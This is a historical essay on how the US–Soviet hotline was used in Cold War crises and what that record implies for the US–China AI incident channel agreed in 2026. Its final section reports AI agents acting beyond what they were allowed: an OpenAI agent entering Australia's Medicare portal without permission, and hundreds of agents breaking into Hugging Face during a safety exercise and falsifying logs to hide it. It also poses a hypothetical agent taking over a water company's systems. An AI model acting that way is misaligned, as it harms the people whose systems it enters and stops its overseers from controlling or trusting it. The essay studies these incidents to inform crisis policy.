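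After the shooting, an honest message from the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, might have done some good. An early admission of a mistake would have limited the anger in Washington, where officials were already accusing Moscow of killing the passengers deliberately. But Andropov's government did not want to admit a mistake. It later recovered the aircraft's flight recorders and kept that secret for nine years. Miller warns that dishonest users can send false information over a hotline as easily as true information. If Andropov had used the hotline to repeat the first Soviet story, he would have damaged its credibility as well as his own.

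The Soviet government responded similarly to the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station on 26 April 1986. Workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later, and Moscow published a statement of a few sentences only after Sweden had asked questions. The Soviet government declined an American offer of technical help.

Nobody in Washington seems to have mistaken the radioactivity from Chernobyl for a nuclear attack, so the accident posed little danger of war. The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents did not apply, because it covered incidents that might detonate a nuclear weapon. A prompt warning would mainly have helped people downwind in Poland and Scandinavia, whose governments were not on the hotline. In September 1986, through the International Atomic Energy Agency, states adopted a convention requiring early notification of any reactor accident likely to affect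 other countries.

Moscow's secrecy in these two cases was partly policy, but local commanders and officials also told their superiors less than they knew. The leaders therefore could not have given a full account in the first hours even if they had wanted to.

### Alarms that only one side knew about

On 9 November 1979 computers at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, though he was not aboard. Officers checked the radars and satellites directly, found no missiles, and decided within about six minutes that the warning was false. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused two more false warnings, and some bomber crews started their engines.

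The two governments had prepared for something very like this. Under the 1976 protocol, an American officer could have sent Moscow the code "ATOM 222", for unidentified objects on a warning system, and expected an urgent reply. No such message is known from 1979 or 1980. The officers had probably made up their minds before Moscow could have replied. A reply would also have been little use to them, because Moscow would have denied an attack whether or not it had launched missiles, so they needed evidence from their own sensors.

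A message from Washington to Moscow would have been more useful. Soviet intelligence might have noticed American fighters and a command aircraft taking off for no visible reason. One sentence saying that a computer had failed and the alert was over would have explained it. Moscow instead learned of the November alarm after the press had reported it. Five days after the alarm, Brezhnev sent Carter a private message through ordinary diplomatic channels, complaining that such errors were extremely dangerous. The National Security Archive has since published the message. Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the draft American reply was needlessly insulting.

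On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning satellite signalled that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false, and the American government knew nothing about the incident.

Six weeks later NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on higher alert. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the American air force in Europe, noticed unusual activity and advised against raising American readiness in response, without knowing how worried the Soviets might be. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviews the work of the American intelligence agencies, concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger.

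Historians still disagree about how frightened the Soviet leaders were. Sceptics point out that no Politburo record shows the leadership preparing for an imminent attack during the exercise, and that alerts in a few air units could have been routine precautions. The board had more secret intelligence than the sceptics do, but it too was judging Soviet fears from the outside. The alert in East Germany and Poland is well established, but a war scare in the Kremlin is much less certain.

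Reagan had not heard about any Soviet fear of the exercise, so he could not have calmed it. If Andropov was afraid, he could have asked about the exercise over the hotline, but there were good reasons not to. Asking would have shown the Americans what Soviet intelligence was watching and how nervous it was. If he expected a surprise attack, he would also have assumed that Washington would lie. According to an analysis of nuclear risks quoted by Miller, hotlines "only work if both sides trust the person on the other end" to want a way out of the crisis. Two months after the Korean airliner was shot down, the two sides had very little of that trust.

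Telling Moscow about the exercise in advance would have been safer. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 required European states to announce large troop manoeuvres, but not a headquarters exercise with few troops in the field.

### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

The two governments created a separate channel for such announcements in the late 1980s. The American senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had proposed centres where officials from both countries could work together on dangers such as nuclear terrorism. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed at their Geneva summit in November 1985 to have experts study the idea, and negotiations began in May 1986. Shultz and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, signed an agreement in Washington on 15 September 1987. It was narrower than the senators had wanted. Each side would run a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in its own capital, and the centres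 would exchange notifications.

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres opened in 1988. The American one is in the State Department, and the Soviet one was in the Ministry of Defence. Staff were on duty around the clock and exchanged faxes over a satellite link separate from the hotline. At first they handled notices of missile launches under the 1971 accidents agreement and a 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. They soon also handled the inspection notices and data required by the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles.

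A missile test shows how the system worked. Under an agreement of May 1988, a government planning to launch an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile had to give at least 24 hours' notice. An officer at its centre sent the planned date, launch area and impact area to the other centre, where an officer passed them to the people who ran the warning system. They then knew what the missile was when it appeared on their screens, without having to wake a president or interpret his wording.

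In September 1989 the two governments extended the same idea to exercises, agreeing to give each other at least 14 days' notice of one major exercise a year involving heavy bombers. Even this agreement would not have covered Able Archer, a NATO headquarters exercise, but it dealt with the same problem of one side rehearsing nuclear war while the other watched.

The centres could not replace the hotline, because their staff could not make promises for a president, bargain over a ceasefire or explain why a fleet had changed course. Under the 1971 agreement, the hotline also remained the main channel for urgent messages about nuclear incidents. But a leader could choose not to use the hotline, as Andropov did in September 1983 and perhaps in November, while the centres' officers had to communicate whenever the agreements required it. The agreements specified which events they had to report,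 what to include and how far in advance to do it.

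## Did the hotline prevent escalation, or did it reassure and signal?

Good evidence shows that leaders used the hotline to reassure and to signal, but the evidence that it prevented escalation is much weaker. The strongest case for prevention is the *Liberty* exchange of 8 June 1967, but nobody has shown that a Soviet or Egyptian commander was about to act on a misunderstanding. On 10 June 1967 and 12 December 1971, the leader who wrote first was applying pressure.

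Scholars mostly agree on these events. They disagree about what a hotline message added to the same words from an ambassador.

### What scholars have credited it with

Thomas Schelling and Desmond Ball agreed with the official view that fast contact between leaders reduces misunderstandings. Schelling's *Arms and Influence* came out in 1966, before any leader had used the line in a crisis, so it could only predict the line's effect. By 1984 he was discussing how leaders might misuse the line, and he was disappointed that so few further measures had followed it. Ball doubted that the hotline could survive a nuclear exchange, but he wanted a better one. According to Miller, he called the costs "virtually insignificant" and the possible benefit incalculable. That argument would justify having a hotline even if the line had achieved nothing in 1967 or 1973.

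Leaders kept using the hotline after their embassies could send messages just as quickly, so speed cannot explain its continued use. The political scientist Robert Jervis suggested in 1970 that using the line added emphasis to a message. Haraldur Egilsson later argued that simply activating it conveyed urgency. For both, a leader's choice of channel was part of his message, which explains why Kissinger chose a slower route in 1971. In earlier work, Eszter and Agnes Simon thought the choice conveyed cooperative intentions or good will. Kosygin's ultimatum of 10 June 1967 fits Egilsson's account better, because a threat can be urgent but hardly expresses good will.

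Egilsson was also a sceptic. In *The Origins, Use and Development of Hot Line Diplomacy* (2006), published by the Dutch international relations institute Clingendael, he argued that governments had increasingly valued hotlines for prestige rather than for their usefulness in crises. Britain had tried to join the original Soviet–American arrangement. Prestige helps explain why so many governments wanted hotlines, including governments on friendly terms, such as the United States and India in 2015, but it does not show whether the Moscow line was useful to Johnson and Kosygin.

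In their 2017 article, Simon and Simon found only partial support for Johnson's claim that the hotline had eased the 1967 crisis. Moscow used it to share information, they found, but also to hide its intentions, gain time, bargain, assign blame and threaten force. They judged it a poor way to negotiate. They also objected, as other writers tend not to, that when two leaders settle matters within hours, their allies lose the chance to be consulted about their own fate.

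In 2020, Miller called the hotline "simply a conduit" whose messages could calm or inflame. In his view, the hotline intensified the crisis at one critical moment in June 1967. He cites McNamara, who remembered Kosygin telling Johnson, in effect, that if he wanted war, he would get it. Kosygin's actual message was more conditional, but McNamara's memory shows how it sounded in Washington.

Miller also warned that fast, clear communication can do harm when a government needs some ambiguity to back down without losing face. Brezhnev benefited from such ambiguity on 25 October 1973, when he accepted observers without mentioning the American alert.

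Miller still thought the line worth having as an insurance policy. He quotes Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, who was less confident. Discussing a possible crisis between the United States and China, O'Hanlon warned that hotlines could be used for propaganda and deception and might even make a crisis worse.

Part of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "communication". Taylor and Bean (2022), in *Close Calls*, complain that scholars have not critically examined what the word means in discussions of nuclear hotlines, and find several competing conceptions of it in the institutional accounts. Schelling's case depends mainly on information reaching a leader in time, while Jervis's depends on how seriously the leader takes it. A hotline message could arrive too late and still be taken seriously.

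### Trust for the length of a crisis

In 2020 Simon and Simon asked why a government that distrusted its rival's letters would believe the same words sent over the hotline. Earlier accounts, including their own, had left this question open. Simon and Simon concluded that using the hotline could change, for a few days, how the two leaders treated each other.

Their explanation draws on role theory, a branch of sociology which holds that people act according to what they think is expected of them in a situation. American and Soviet leaders normally acted as rivals, each guarding against deceit by the other. When one of them started an exchange on the hotline, he set that role aside and wrote as if he trusted the other, which put pressure on the other to reply in the same spirit. Role theorists call this altercasting. If it worked, each man accepted some risk of being deceived, in the hope that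 the other meant well.

No rule or penalty enforced the expectation of trust, which Simon and Simon trace to the Cuban Missile Crisis. Khrushchev had falsely promised Kennedy that he would not put missiles in Cuba, and the lie discredited the diplomatic channels between them. They then had to rely on each other's promises to end the crisis. Khrushchev described carrying out their agreement as a test of whether they could trust each other in later disputes. On this account, the hotline gave their successors a very limited trust, the belief that neither side wanted to start a nuclear war.

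Simon and Simon expect this to work only if both leaders see the situation as a crisis and the exchange stays private. Personal trust must also be missing or in doubt, because leaders who already trust each other can use any channel.

Kosygin and Johnson fit the last condition well. In February 1965 American aircraft bombed North Vietnam while Kosygin was visiting Hanoi, and he did not answer a letter from Johnson for the next two years. He agreed to a confidential correspondence only in February 1967, just over three months before the Six-Day War.

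Nixon and Brezhnev had a much better relationship. At their 1972 summit, Brezhnev helped Nixon hide from Secretary of State William Rogers that Kissinger and Dobrynin had already negotiated one of the agreements in secret. Simon and Simon argue that in October 1973 the two leaders used the hotline only when that relationship came under strain.

By their account, the trust gained through the hotline lasted about five days in 1967, until Israel's advance made Kosygin doubt Johnson again, and about one day after the exchange of 23 October 1973. They conclude that such trust cannot last long when deeds do not match words.

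The theory explains the cooperative tone of many messages, but there are four problems with it:

- The condition about personal trust is very loose. It covers leaders who never trusted each other, leaders whose trust has faded, and leaders who are unsure whether their trust will survive a crisis. Almost any two leaders in a nuclear crisis belong to one of these groups.
- The authors treat hedging as a sign of distrust. On 10 June 1967 Johnson wrote calmly to Kosygin while ordering the Sixth Fleet to move. They note that he kept his hedging to other channels, but a man who takes precautions elsewhere may be cooperating without trusting anyone.
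- They distinguish trust from ordinary cooperation, which can also come from shared interests or coercion. To show trust, they need evidence that a leader made himself vulnerable. When Kosygin accepted Johnson's word about the American carriers, his own intelligence service had already noticed nothing unusual.
- They consider it unimportant whether a leader truly trusts or only acts as if he does, because the behaviour is the same. But a leader who is simply afraid of war may behave that way too.

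The study leaves out the 1971 India–Pakistan war, which would have been a useful test of its theory. Nixon and Brezhnev had started to develop trust only that August, Washington certainly saw a crisis, and the hotline message seems to have stayed private until the fighting ended. Nixon still used the line to press for an answer, and Moscow sent him a holding reply. This counts against the theory if Moscow also regarded the war as a superpower crisis; otherwise, the theory does not apply.

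The Carter letters do not settle the matter either. In 2024 Simon and Simon concluded that leaders cannot rely on the hotline to create trust outside a superpower crisis, and that none of the six subjects Carter raised was such a crisis. Their conclusion is consistent with the earlier theory but leaves very few cases to test that theory.

### Why believe words that cost nothing?

Game theorists offer a simpler explanation, which does not require either leader to change his attitude to the other. They call a message "cheap talk" if it costs the sender nothing, whether or not it is true. A costly signal is an action that a bluffer would find too expensive or dangerous to copy, such as moving a fleet, which takes fuel and risks a clash. Hotline messages were cheap talk in this sense, because a few lines on a teleprinter cost almost nothing to send.

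An unverified message can still be informative, but only if a government that would have to lie is less likely to send it than one telling the truth. To use invented figures, suppose a government thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that some approaching aircraft are harmless. If they are, the other side will certainly say so. If a hostile government would always say so too, the estimate stays at 70 per cent after the message. If a hostile government would tell that lie only one time in five, the estimate rises to 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2), or about 92 per cent.

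A leader might avoid lying over the hotline because the other side can check what he says. Johnson's denial about the carriers was believable partly because Soviet ships were watching them. The Soviets could also check his assurance about the aircraft he sent to the *Liberty*, since they would soon have found out if the planes had attacked anyone.

A president might also avoid lying over the hotline because, if he used it to cover an attack, he could not expect Moscow to believe him in the next crisis. He may also have nothing to gain from lying. Neither government wanted to fight over a mistake, so each had reason to explain a movement that the other might misread.

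These reasons are weaker when the two sides want different things. When Kosygin rejected Johnson's assurance about Israel on 10 June, he had grounds to suspect that Johnson was giving Israel time to finish.

Leaders were generally more believable about their own forces than about their allies. Kosygin believed Johnson about American carriers and aircraft, but not about Israel. In October 1973 Nixon's promise to restrain Israel reassured Brezhnev for only a day, because Israel kept fighting. In 1971 Nixon doubted Soviet assurances about India. A leader can know what his own navy is doing and give it orders, but he can only press an ally. In at least one clear exception to this pattern, Carter did not believe Brezhnev's claim that Afghan leaders had invited Soviet troops, because those troops had just killed the country's leader.

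Simon and Simon are right that privacy makes it easier to write candidly. It also makes a threat less risky, because a leader who backs down from a public threat loses face. Kosygin could have dropped his private ultimatum without public humiliation. Washington still took it seriously, partly because Syria mattered to Moscow and the Soviet Union had publicly broken off relations with Israel about two hours earlier.

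Actions that take resources or carry risk are harder to fake than words, but they can be hard to interpret. The alert of October 1973 was expensive and plainly deliberate, yet Dobrynin thought it was really aimed at the American public. Nixon could have told Moscow what the alert was meant to achieve, although an explanation would have been easier to fake. Hotline messages were most useful for this kind of explanation, when the other side could see an action but had to guess its purpose.

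Any leader could mark a message as urgent by sending it over the hotline, so the emphasis also depended on leaders using the line rarely. This is why Simon and Simon were troubled by Kosygin's suggestion at Glassboro that Johnson use it whenever he liked.

### What each message added

The table covers the ten episodes in which the hotline was certainly used, with the wars of 1967 and 1973 divided into their main exchanges. "Sooner" means sooner than the same content arrived, or could have arrived, by another route.

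| Episode | New information? | Sooner? | Changed conduct? | Worked as a signal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak of war, 5 June 1967 | Little | Yes, but a few hours' delay would have done no harm | It opened a direct correspondence | Yes, of concern |
| American carriers, 6 June 1967 | No, the embassy had already complained | No | Yes, Moscow checked and the charge disappeared from its media | Yes, it carried Johnson's personal word |
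| USS *Liberty*, 8 June 1967 | Yes | Yes, probably by minutes | Kosygin informed Egypt; no military effect is known | Yes, of reassurance |
| Soviet ultimatum, 10 June 1967 | Yes, an explicit military threat | Probably | Probably, Washington pressed Israel and moved its fleet | Yes, of menace, then of calm |
| India and Pakistan, December 1971 | Little | No | At most, a firmer Soviet assurance | Doubtful |
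| Broken ceasefire, 23 October 1973 | Yes, Nixon's commitment | No evidence | It eased Soviet doubts for a day; Israel fought on | Yes, of urgency |
| Trapped Egyptian army, 26–27 October 1973 | Some | No | It may have hurried a supply convoy | Yes, but confidence did not last |
| Arms talks, March 1977 | Yes, Carter's proposals | By some hours | Brezhnev's tone improved | Badly, it alarmed Moscow |
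| Lebanon, October 1978 | Some | No, the embassy could have matched it | Possibly, among many other appeals | Yes, of cooperation |
| China and Vietnam, February 1979 | Some | Unknown | Nothing visible | No, it failed to reassure |
| Soviet brigade in Cuba, September 1979 | Little | Unknown | No | No, Brezhnev thought the issue contrived |
| Afghanistan, December 1979 | Little | Unknown | No | Yes, of anger |
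| Poland, December 1980 | Notice of a public statement | By hours at most | Unlikely by itself | A warning, which Brezhnev ignored |
| Lebanon, June 1982 | Little | Unknown | No evidence | Yes, of urgency |

Some of these entries are matters of judgement. Another reader might give the hotline more credit for the second UN resolution of 23 October 1973, for example, or less for Brezhnev's better tone in 1977.

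Only the *Liberty* exchange closely matches what Schelling and Ball had in mind, because it explained a military movement that Kosygin might have misread.

The exchange about the carriers is better evidence for Jervis, because Moscow acted on a complaint it had already heard from an American diplomat. But the change affected newspapers and broadcasts, and there is no sign that it stopped a military step.

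Anyone who credits the hotline with calming the crisis of 10 June must also count Kosygin's ultimatum against it.

### The problem of proof

Simon and Simon acknowledge that both crises in their 2020 study ended well. They chose these cases partly because the documents were available, and they defend the choice as suitable for early research, when the aim is to find possible causes. They do not claim that the hotline was the only cause of the good outcomes. The other explanations they list include deterrence, the two sides' interests, the balance of forces and control over allies.

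Two successes cannot show that the hotline makes success more likely, because both crises might have ended the same way without it. Researchers would normally compare them with failures, but Moscow and Washington never went to war. The invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 and the Able Archer exercise in 1983 also led to no war between them, though no leader is known to have used the hotline in either case.

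The absence of a superpower war in 1967, 1971 and 1973 is weak evidence that the hotline prevented escalation. If the regional war in each of those years had carried a 5 per cent risk of a superpower war, the chance of avoiding one all three times would have been 0.95³, or about 86 per cent. If the hotline had halved the risk each time, the chance would have been 0.975³, or about 93 per cent. Avoiding a superpower war all three times is therefore only about 1.08 times as likely with an effective hotline as with a useless one. These risks are assumptions, but the evidence would be similarly weak whenever a superpower war was already unlikely.

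Leaders also tended to use the line when events were going badly. In 1973, Brezhnev used it after the ceasefire had broken down. A simple comparison of crises with and without hotline messages could therefore make the line look harmful even if it helped.

Without the hotline, the June 1967 crisis could plausibly have been calmer or more dangerous, and nobody can test which. Kosygin might have sent his ultimatum through the embassy, where translation and delivery could have taken hours. Israel might have stopped before Johnson read it, and the tense morning in the Situation Room might never have happened. But Johnson's answer would also have been slower, and if Israel had kept advancing, Kosygin would have spent those hours without a reply.

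The hotline may also have helped when nobody used it. Schelling thought the two governments had shown each other, by setting it up, that they understood the need for prompt contact in an emergency. A leader might have waited before taking a dangerous step because he knew he could ask the other side for an explanation. Such a pause would leave little trace in the archives unless someone recorded the reason for it.

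### What would show prevention

To show that a hotline message prevented escalation, historians would need a record of what the receiving government was about to do before the message arrived, ideally an order to intervene or raise military readiness. They would also need evidence that the message reached the people responsible before they learned its contents from another source, and that it led them to cancel or postpone the step. If an ally stopped fighting or a fleet moved in the same hour, the documents would have to show whether the leaders acted on that event or on the message.

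For the *Liberty*, evidence that the hotline prevented escalation would have to come from Soviet or Egyptian military records from 8 June. A log might show that an officer had reported American aircraft heading for Egypt as a possible attack, and that his superiors ordered him to stand down after reading Johnson's explanation. If nobody was alarmed, the message would still count as successful reassurance, but it would not have prevented escalation.

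To judge the hotline's effect on 10 June, historians would need the orders the Soviet leadership gave its forces before and after Johnson's first reply. If the leadership had ordered an intervention and withdrew the order while Israel was still advancing, the reply would deserve much of the credit. If it withdrew the order only after Israel stopped, or never gave one, the case that the hotline prevented escalation would be much weaker.

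The boldest claim is that a hotline message kept Washington from mistaking a stray missile for an attack in 1984. According to an article by RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, the missile was heading towards Hamburg. This would be a clear case of prevention if it were documented. The message's text and transmission time would establish that Moscow sent a warning, but only American warning records could show whether anyone had mistaken the missile for an attack, and whether the message corrected them before their own radars did.

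## What does the record imply for AI crisis channels?

An AI crisis channel is an agreed way for governments to notify or question each other about a dangerous event involving an AI system. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set one up. The hotline's record suggests that such a channel could help in cases like the *Liberty*, when one side sees something alarming and the other can explain it. But Johnson already knew what his aircraft were doing when he wrote to Kosygin. In two of the best-known AI incidents of 2026, by contrast, the developer took a week or more to find out what its system had done, and a faster line between capitals would not have shortened that delay.

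### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese government announced an AI dialogue but gave no date, and Washington at first made no similar statement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. By September the United States wanted a "notification mechanism" for serious incidents, according to Dominican Republic Post's *What's the US–China AI 'hotline' that Trump plans to pitch to Xi* (2026), published a few days before Xi Jinping and Trump met in Washington.

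Trade negotiators under Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met from 20 to 23 September to work out the details. They set up the dialogue, held its first session and agreed on the incident channel, according to the Chinese Commerce Ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

The White House announced the result late on 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Beijing followed the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both texts. The American text refers to "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text refers to "AI incidents". The Americans expected the next exchange "by November" and the Chinese "in November".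 Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes the channel in a single sentence.

The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to use the term super intelligence. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". This disagreement is trivial, but the two governments also left more important matters open. In what they published about the channel, neither defined an incident, named who would send and receive notices, or set a time for a reply. The 1963 memorandum was also vague about emergencies, but it included an annex on cables and teleprinters.

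On 10 November Bessent was still saying that the two countries "are establishing" the channel, according to a paraphrase in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He said it would let either side promptly warn the other of "serious" incidents, a restriction that neither September text contains.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which does not mention the incident channel. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China, in its own account, promised greater cooperation on AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither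 government has explained how anyone would monitor the military understanding.

*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, gave 27 November as the date of the next dialogue. It is unclear whether that session took place, and neither government is known to have announced by early December that the channel was working.

### Arguments from the hotline

Researchers had argued for such channels before the summit. Christian Ruhl of Founders Pledge, which advises donors, has written about hotlines as a way to reduce the risk of global catastrophe. The Institute for Security and Technology runs the CATALINK project, which aims to prevent conflict or limit its escalation by building a resilient global communications system. Resilience would address Ball's objection that the Moscow line could not have survived a nuclear exchange. Resilience matters less for an AI incident in peacetime, unless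 the incident has disabled the networks.

Three of the institute's staff, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first emergency. (They wrote that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, but the White House published its text a few hours later.)

Christopher LaRoche came closest to making the *Liberty* argument, in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He wrote that if AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway". He called an AI hotline "a step in the right direction".

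One objection to the comparison is that China may not answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing declined. Soviet leaders answered most of the hotline messages known to have reached them, even Carter's, until the crisis in Poland. Chinese leaders have sometimes used silence to show displeasure, and a new line would not change that habit by itself.

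Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can support. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he says that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. He still expects dialogue to help the two governments understand the risks. The two superpowers of 1963 were rivals too, but a message about a ceasefire revealed little about either side's weapons. A useful message about an AI incident might reveal what a company's best system can do and how the company lost control of it.

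The comparison has a deeper weakness, because the hotline connected the two leaders who could order their forces to stop, while Trump and Xi could not stop a runaway AI agent with a military order. The facts about the agent would also be in a private company's records.

### Twelve weeks in Australia

On 18 June 2026, an agent built by the American company OpenAI entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, without permission. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the entry. The company took at least six weeks to discover the entry and at least ten more days to report it to the government.

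Australia is an American ally, and OpenAI could have reached its officials on any working day. Even with a perfect line between Washington and Canberra, the Australian government would have had to wait for OpenAI to discover the intrusion. If OpenAI had told the American government as soon as it knew, and the American government had used the line that day, Australia would have heard up to six weeks earlier, but no earlier than August.

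Others noticed the July break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, before OpenAI knew that it was responsible. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models took part during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide their actions, according to Reuters reporting cited by VOA. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. OpenAI didn't find out until the 20th that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). If the target had been a Chinese company, Beijing could have spent those four days asking Washington for an explanation that nobody in America yet had.

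The table compares these incidents with cases from the Cold War.

| Case | Who knew the facts? | How soon? | Could the other side check? | Who could speak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft sent to the *Liberty*, 1967 | The US Navy | Before they arrived | Yes, Soviet ships were watching | Johnson |
| Israel's advance, 10 June 1967 | Israel | At once | Yes, Moscow had reports from Damascus | Johnson, at second hand |
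| Chernobyl, 1986 | Plant staff and local officials, in part | Within hours | Only from the fallout, two days later | Soviet leaders, who stayed silent |
| Missile test under the 1988 agreement | The armed forces planning it | At least a day before | Yes, on its warning systems | Officers at the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face knew of the break-in, OpenAI later knew the source | A week after it ended | In part, but the agents had falsified logs | The two companies |
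| Medicare portal, June 2026 | OpenAI | Six to eleven weeks later | Presumably, from the portal's records | OpenAI |

Messages worked best when the sender knew the facts early and the other side could check them. The missile test is the extreme case, because the government that planned it could describe it in advance. Although nobody can give notice of an accident, a company can do so for a risky test, such as the planned OpenAI exercise during which the break-in at Hugging Face happened.

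If a president passed on a company's account of its AI agent, he would be in much the same position as Johnson on 10 June 1967, when Kosygin did not believe Johnson's assurances about Israel. The president would have more power over the company than Johnson had over Israel, but on the first day he might not understand the facts any better.

### A first notice to Beijing

Suppose a water company in a Chinese city loses control of its pumps at 2 a.m. one January night, when it is 1 p.m. in Washington. Three districts have no water, including one with a hospital. By 5 a.m. Chinese engineers have traced the commands to rented servers in the United States. An hour later, an American AI company notices that one of its agents has been working on computers unrelated to its task. The company stops the agent and calls the American government.

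The engineers in China can see the harm but don't know what caused it, while the Americans know at least part of the cause but can't see whether any pumps have stopped. Both governments also have reasons to suspect an attack. CSIS reports that Trump said after the May summit that Xi had spoken to him about American cyberattacks on China. According to AsiaOne, Bessent has alleged that "dangerous" Chinese AI models were involved in cyberattacks.

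In his message about the *Liberty*, Johnson told Kosygin what had happened, what the Soviets were about to see, and what its sole purpose was. He also asked Kosygin to make sure that the right people knew. A first notice to Beijing could follow the same order:

> At 5 p.m. Washington time today, an American company found that one of its AI programs had entered the computers of your city's water company without permission. The company stopped the program at 5:20. We do not know whether it caused damage or whether other copies are running. The United States government did not order or approve this and is not attacking your water supply. We attach the network addresses the program used, and the times it used them, so your engineers can compare them with their own records. Please block any further traffic from these addresses. You may see the company searching its own servers for other copies.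 The company will not connect to your systems again, even to repair them, unless you ask. Please tell the people who run the water supply, and confirm that you have received this. Our duty officer can answer questions at any hour. We will write again by 9 p.m., even if we have learned nothing new.

The notice is about as long as Johnson's average message in June 1967, and it leaves out the company's name, the purpose of the agent's original task and any explanation of the fault. Beijing does not need these details in the first hour, and the Americans may have them wrong. The notice calls the agent a "program" because Chinese has different words for a software agent and a secret agent, and a hurried translator might choose the wrong one.

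### Where the notice could fail

The most important sentence is the denial that any intelligence agency was using the company's systems as cover. The engineers who know the technical facts can say where the program went, but they are the least able to vouch for that denial. Johnson could write about his aircraft's sole purpose because he commanded them. Here, only someone with authority over the intelligence agencies could write the equivalent sentence, and finding that person and getting an answer might delay everything else.

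The company could also be wrong about having stopped the agent, especially if the agent had falsified the logs the company was relying on. Washington made a similar mistake on 24 October 1973, when it assured Brezhnev in Nixon's name that Israel had stopped fighting. If the pumps failed again at 6 p.m., Beijing might conclude that the notice was a trick to make its engineers relax. The sentence about other copies makes the message less reassuring, but it would protect the sender's credibility if the trouble continued.

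Chinese engineers could confirm the addresses and times in the notice, much as Soviet ships could confirm where the American carriers were. This would show that the intrusion was real, but not that it was an accident, because an attacker could supply accurate addresses too.

The timing of the notice may be the best evidence of good faith, because an attacker would hardly want to reveal an operation that its victim had not noticed. Suppose that Beijing at first considers an accident and an attack equally likely, and that Washington would send a notice before the Chinese discovered the intrusion in 60 per cent of accidents but only 5 per cent of deliberate attacks. An early notice would then raise Beijing's estimate of the probability of an accident from 50 to about 92 per cent.

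If the Chinese discovered the intrusion first, their estimate would fall to about 30 per cent. A denial after that would barely help, because most attackers would also deny it. If nine out of ten did, the estimate would rise only to about 32 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show that a notice sent at 7 p.m., six hours after the pumps stopped, would have much less effect than the same notice sent at noon.

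If two governments promise to warn each other of AI incidents, silence will look more suspicious than it would have without the promise, even if the company involved has not noticed what its agent did. On the Australian timetable, Washington would have been silent for weeks without knowing that it had anything to report. The obligation to warn should therefore begin when a company or government learns of an incident, and both sides should expect incidents to be discovered late.

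Even a prompt and accurate notice would be of little use if it reached a Chinese official who needed permission from three ministries before calling the water company.

### A leader or a duty officer?

In June 1967, Moscow did more about the charge against the American carriers when Johnson complained over the hotline than when the embassy complained. This is the best historical argument for a leaders' line, because Beijing might treat a notice from a technical office as Kuznetsov treated the embassy's complaint. A leader can also give assurances about his own government.

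The argument against involving leaders is that they would know little and might escalate the incident. Kosygin's ultimatum occupied Johnson and his senior advisers for a morning. If Xi demanded an explanation from Trump before anyone had traced the agent, Trump would have to guess or say he did not know, and either answer could sound evasive. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers avoided this problem by leaving notices to officers with standing instructions.

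Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that an AI channel would probably also need dedicated technical staff, who could work in the existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, interviewed for the same article, thinks both leaders should be involved quickly if an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

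The two proposals can be combined. A technical desk could send the facts immediately, and a senior official could send the assurance about intent as soon as he had checked it. In the water company's case, the addresses might arrive an hour before the denial, so the engineers could start blocking traffic sooner. But the two messages might contradict each other. Kennedy had to choose between two contradictory letters from Khrushchev in October 1962, and Kuznetsov did not know in June 1967 that Kosygin's message was still unsent. The desk would need to see the senior official's message before it was sent, and the official would need to see the desk's.

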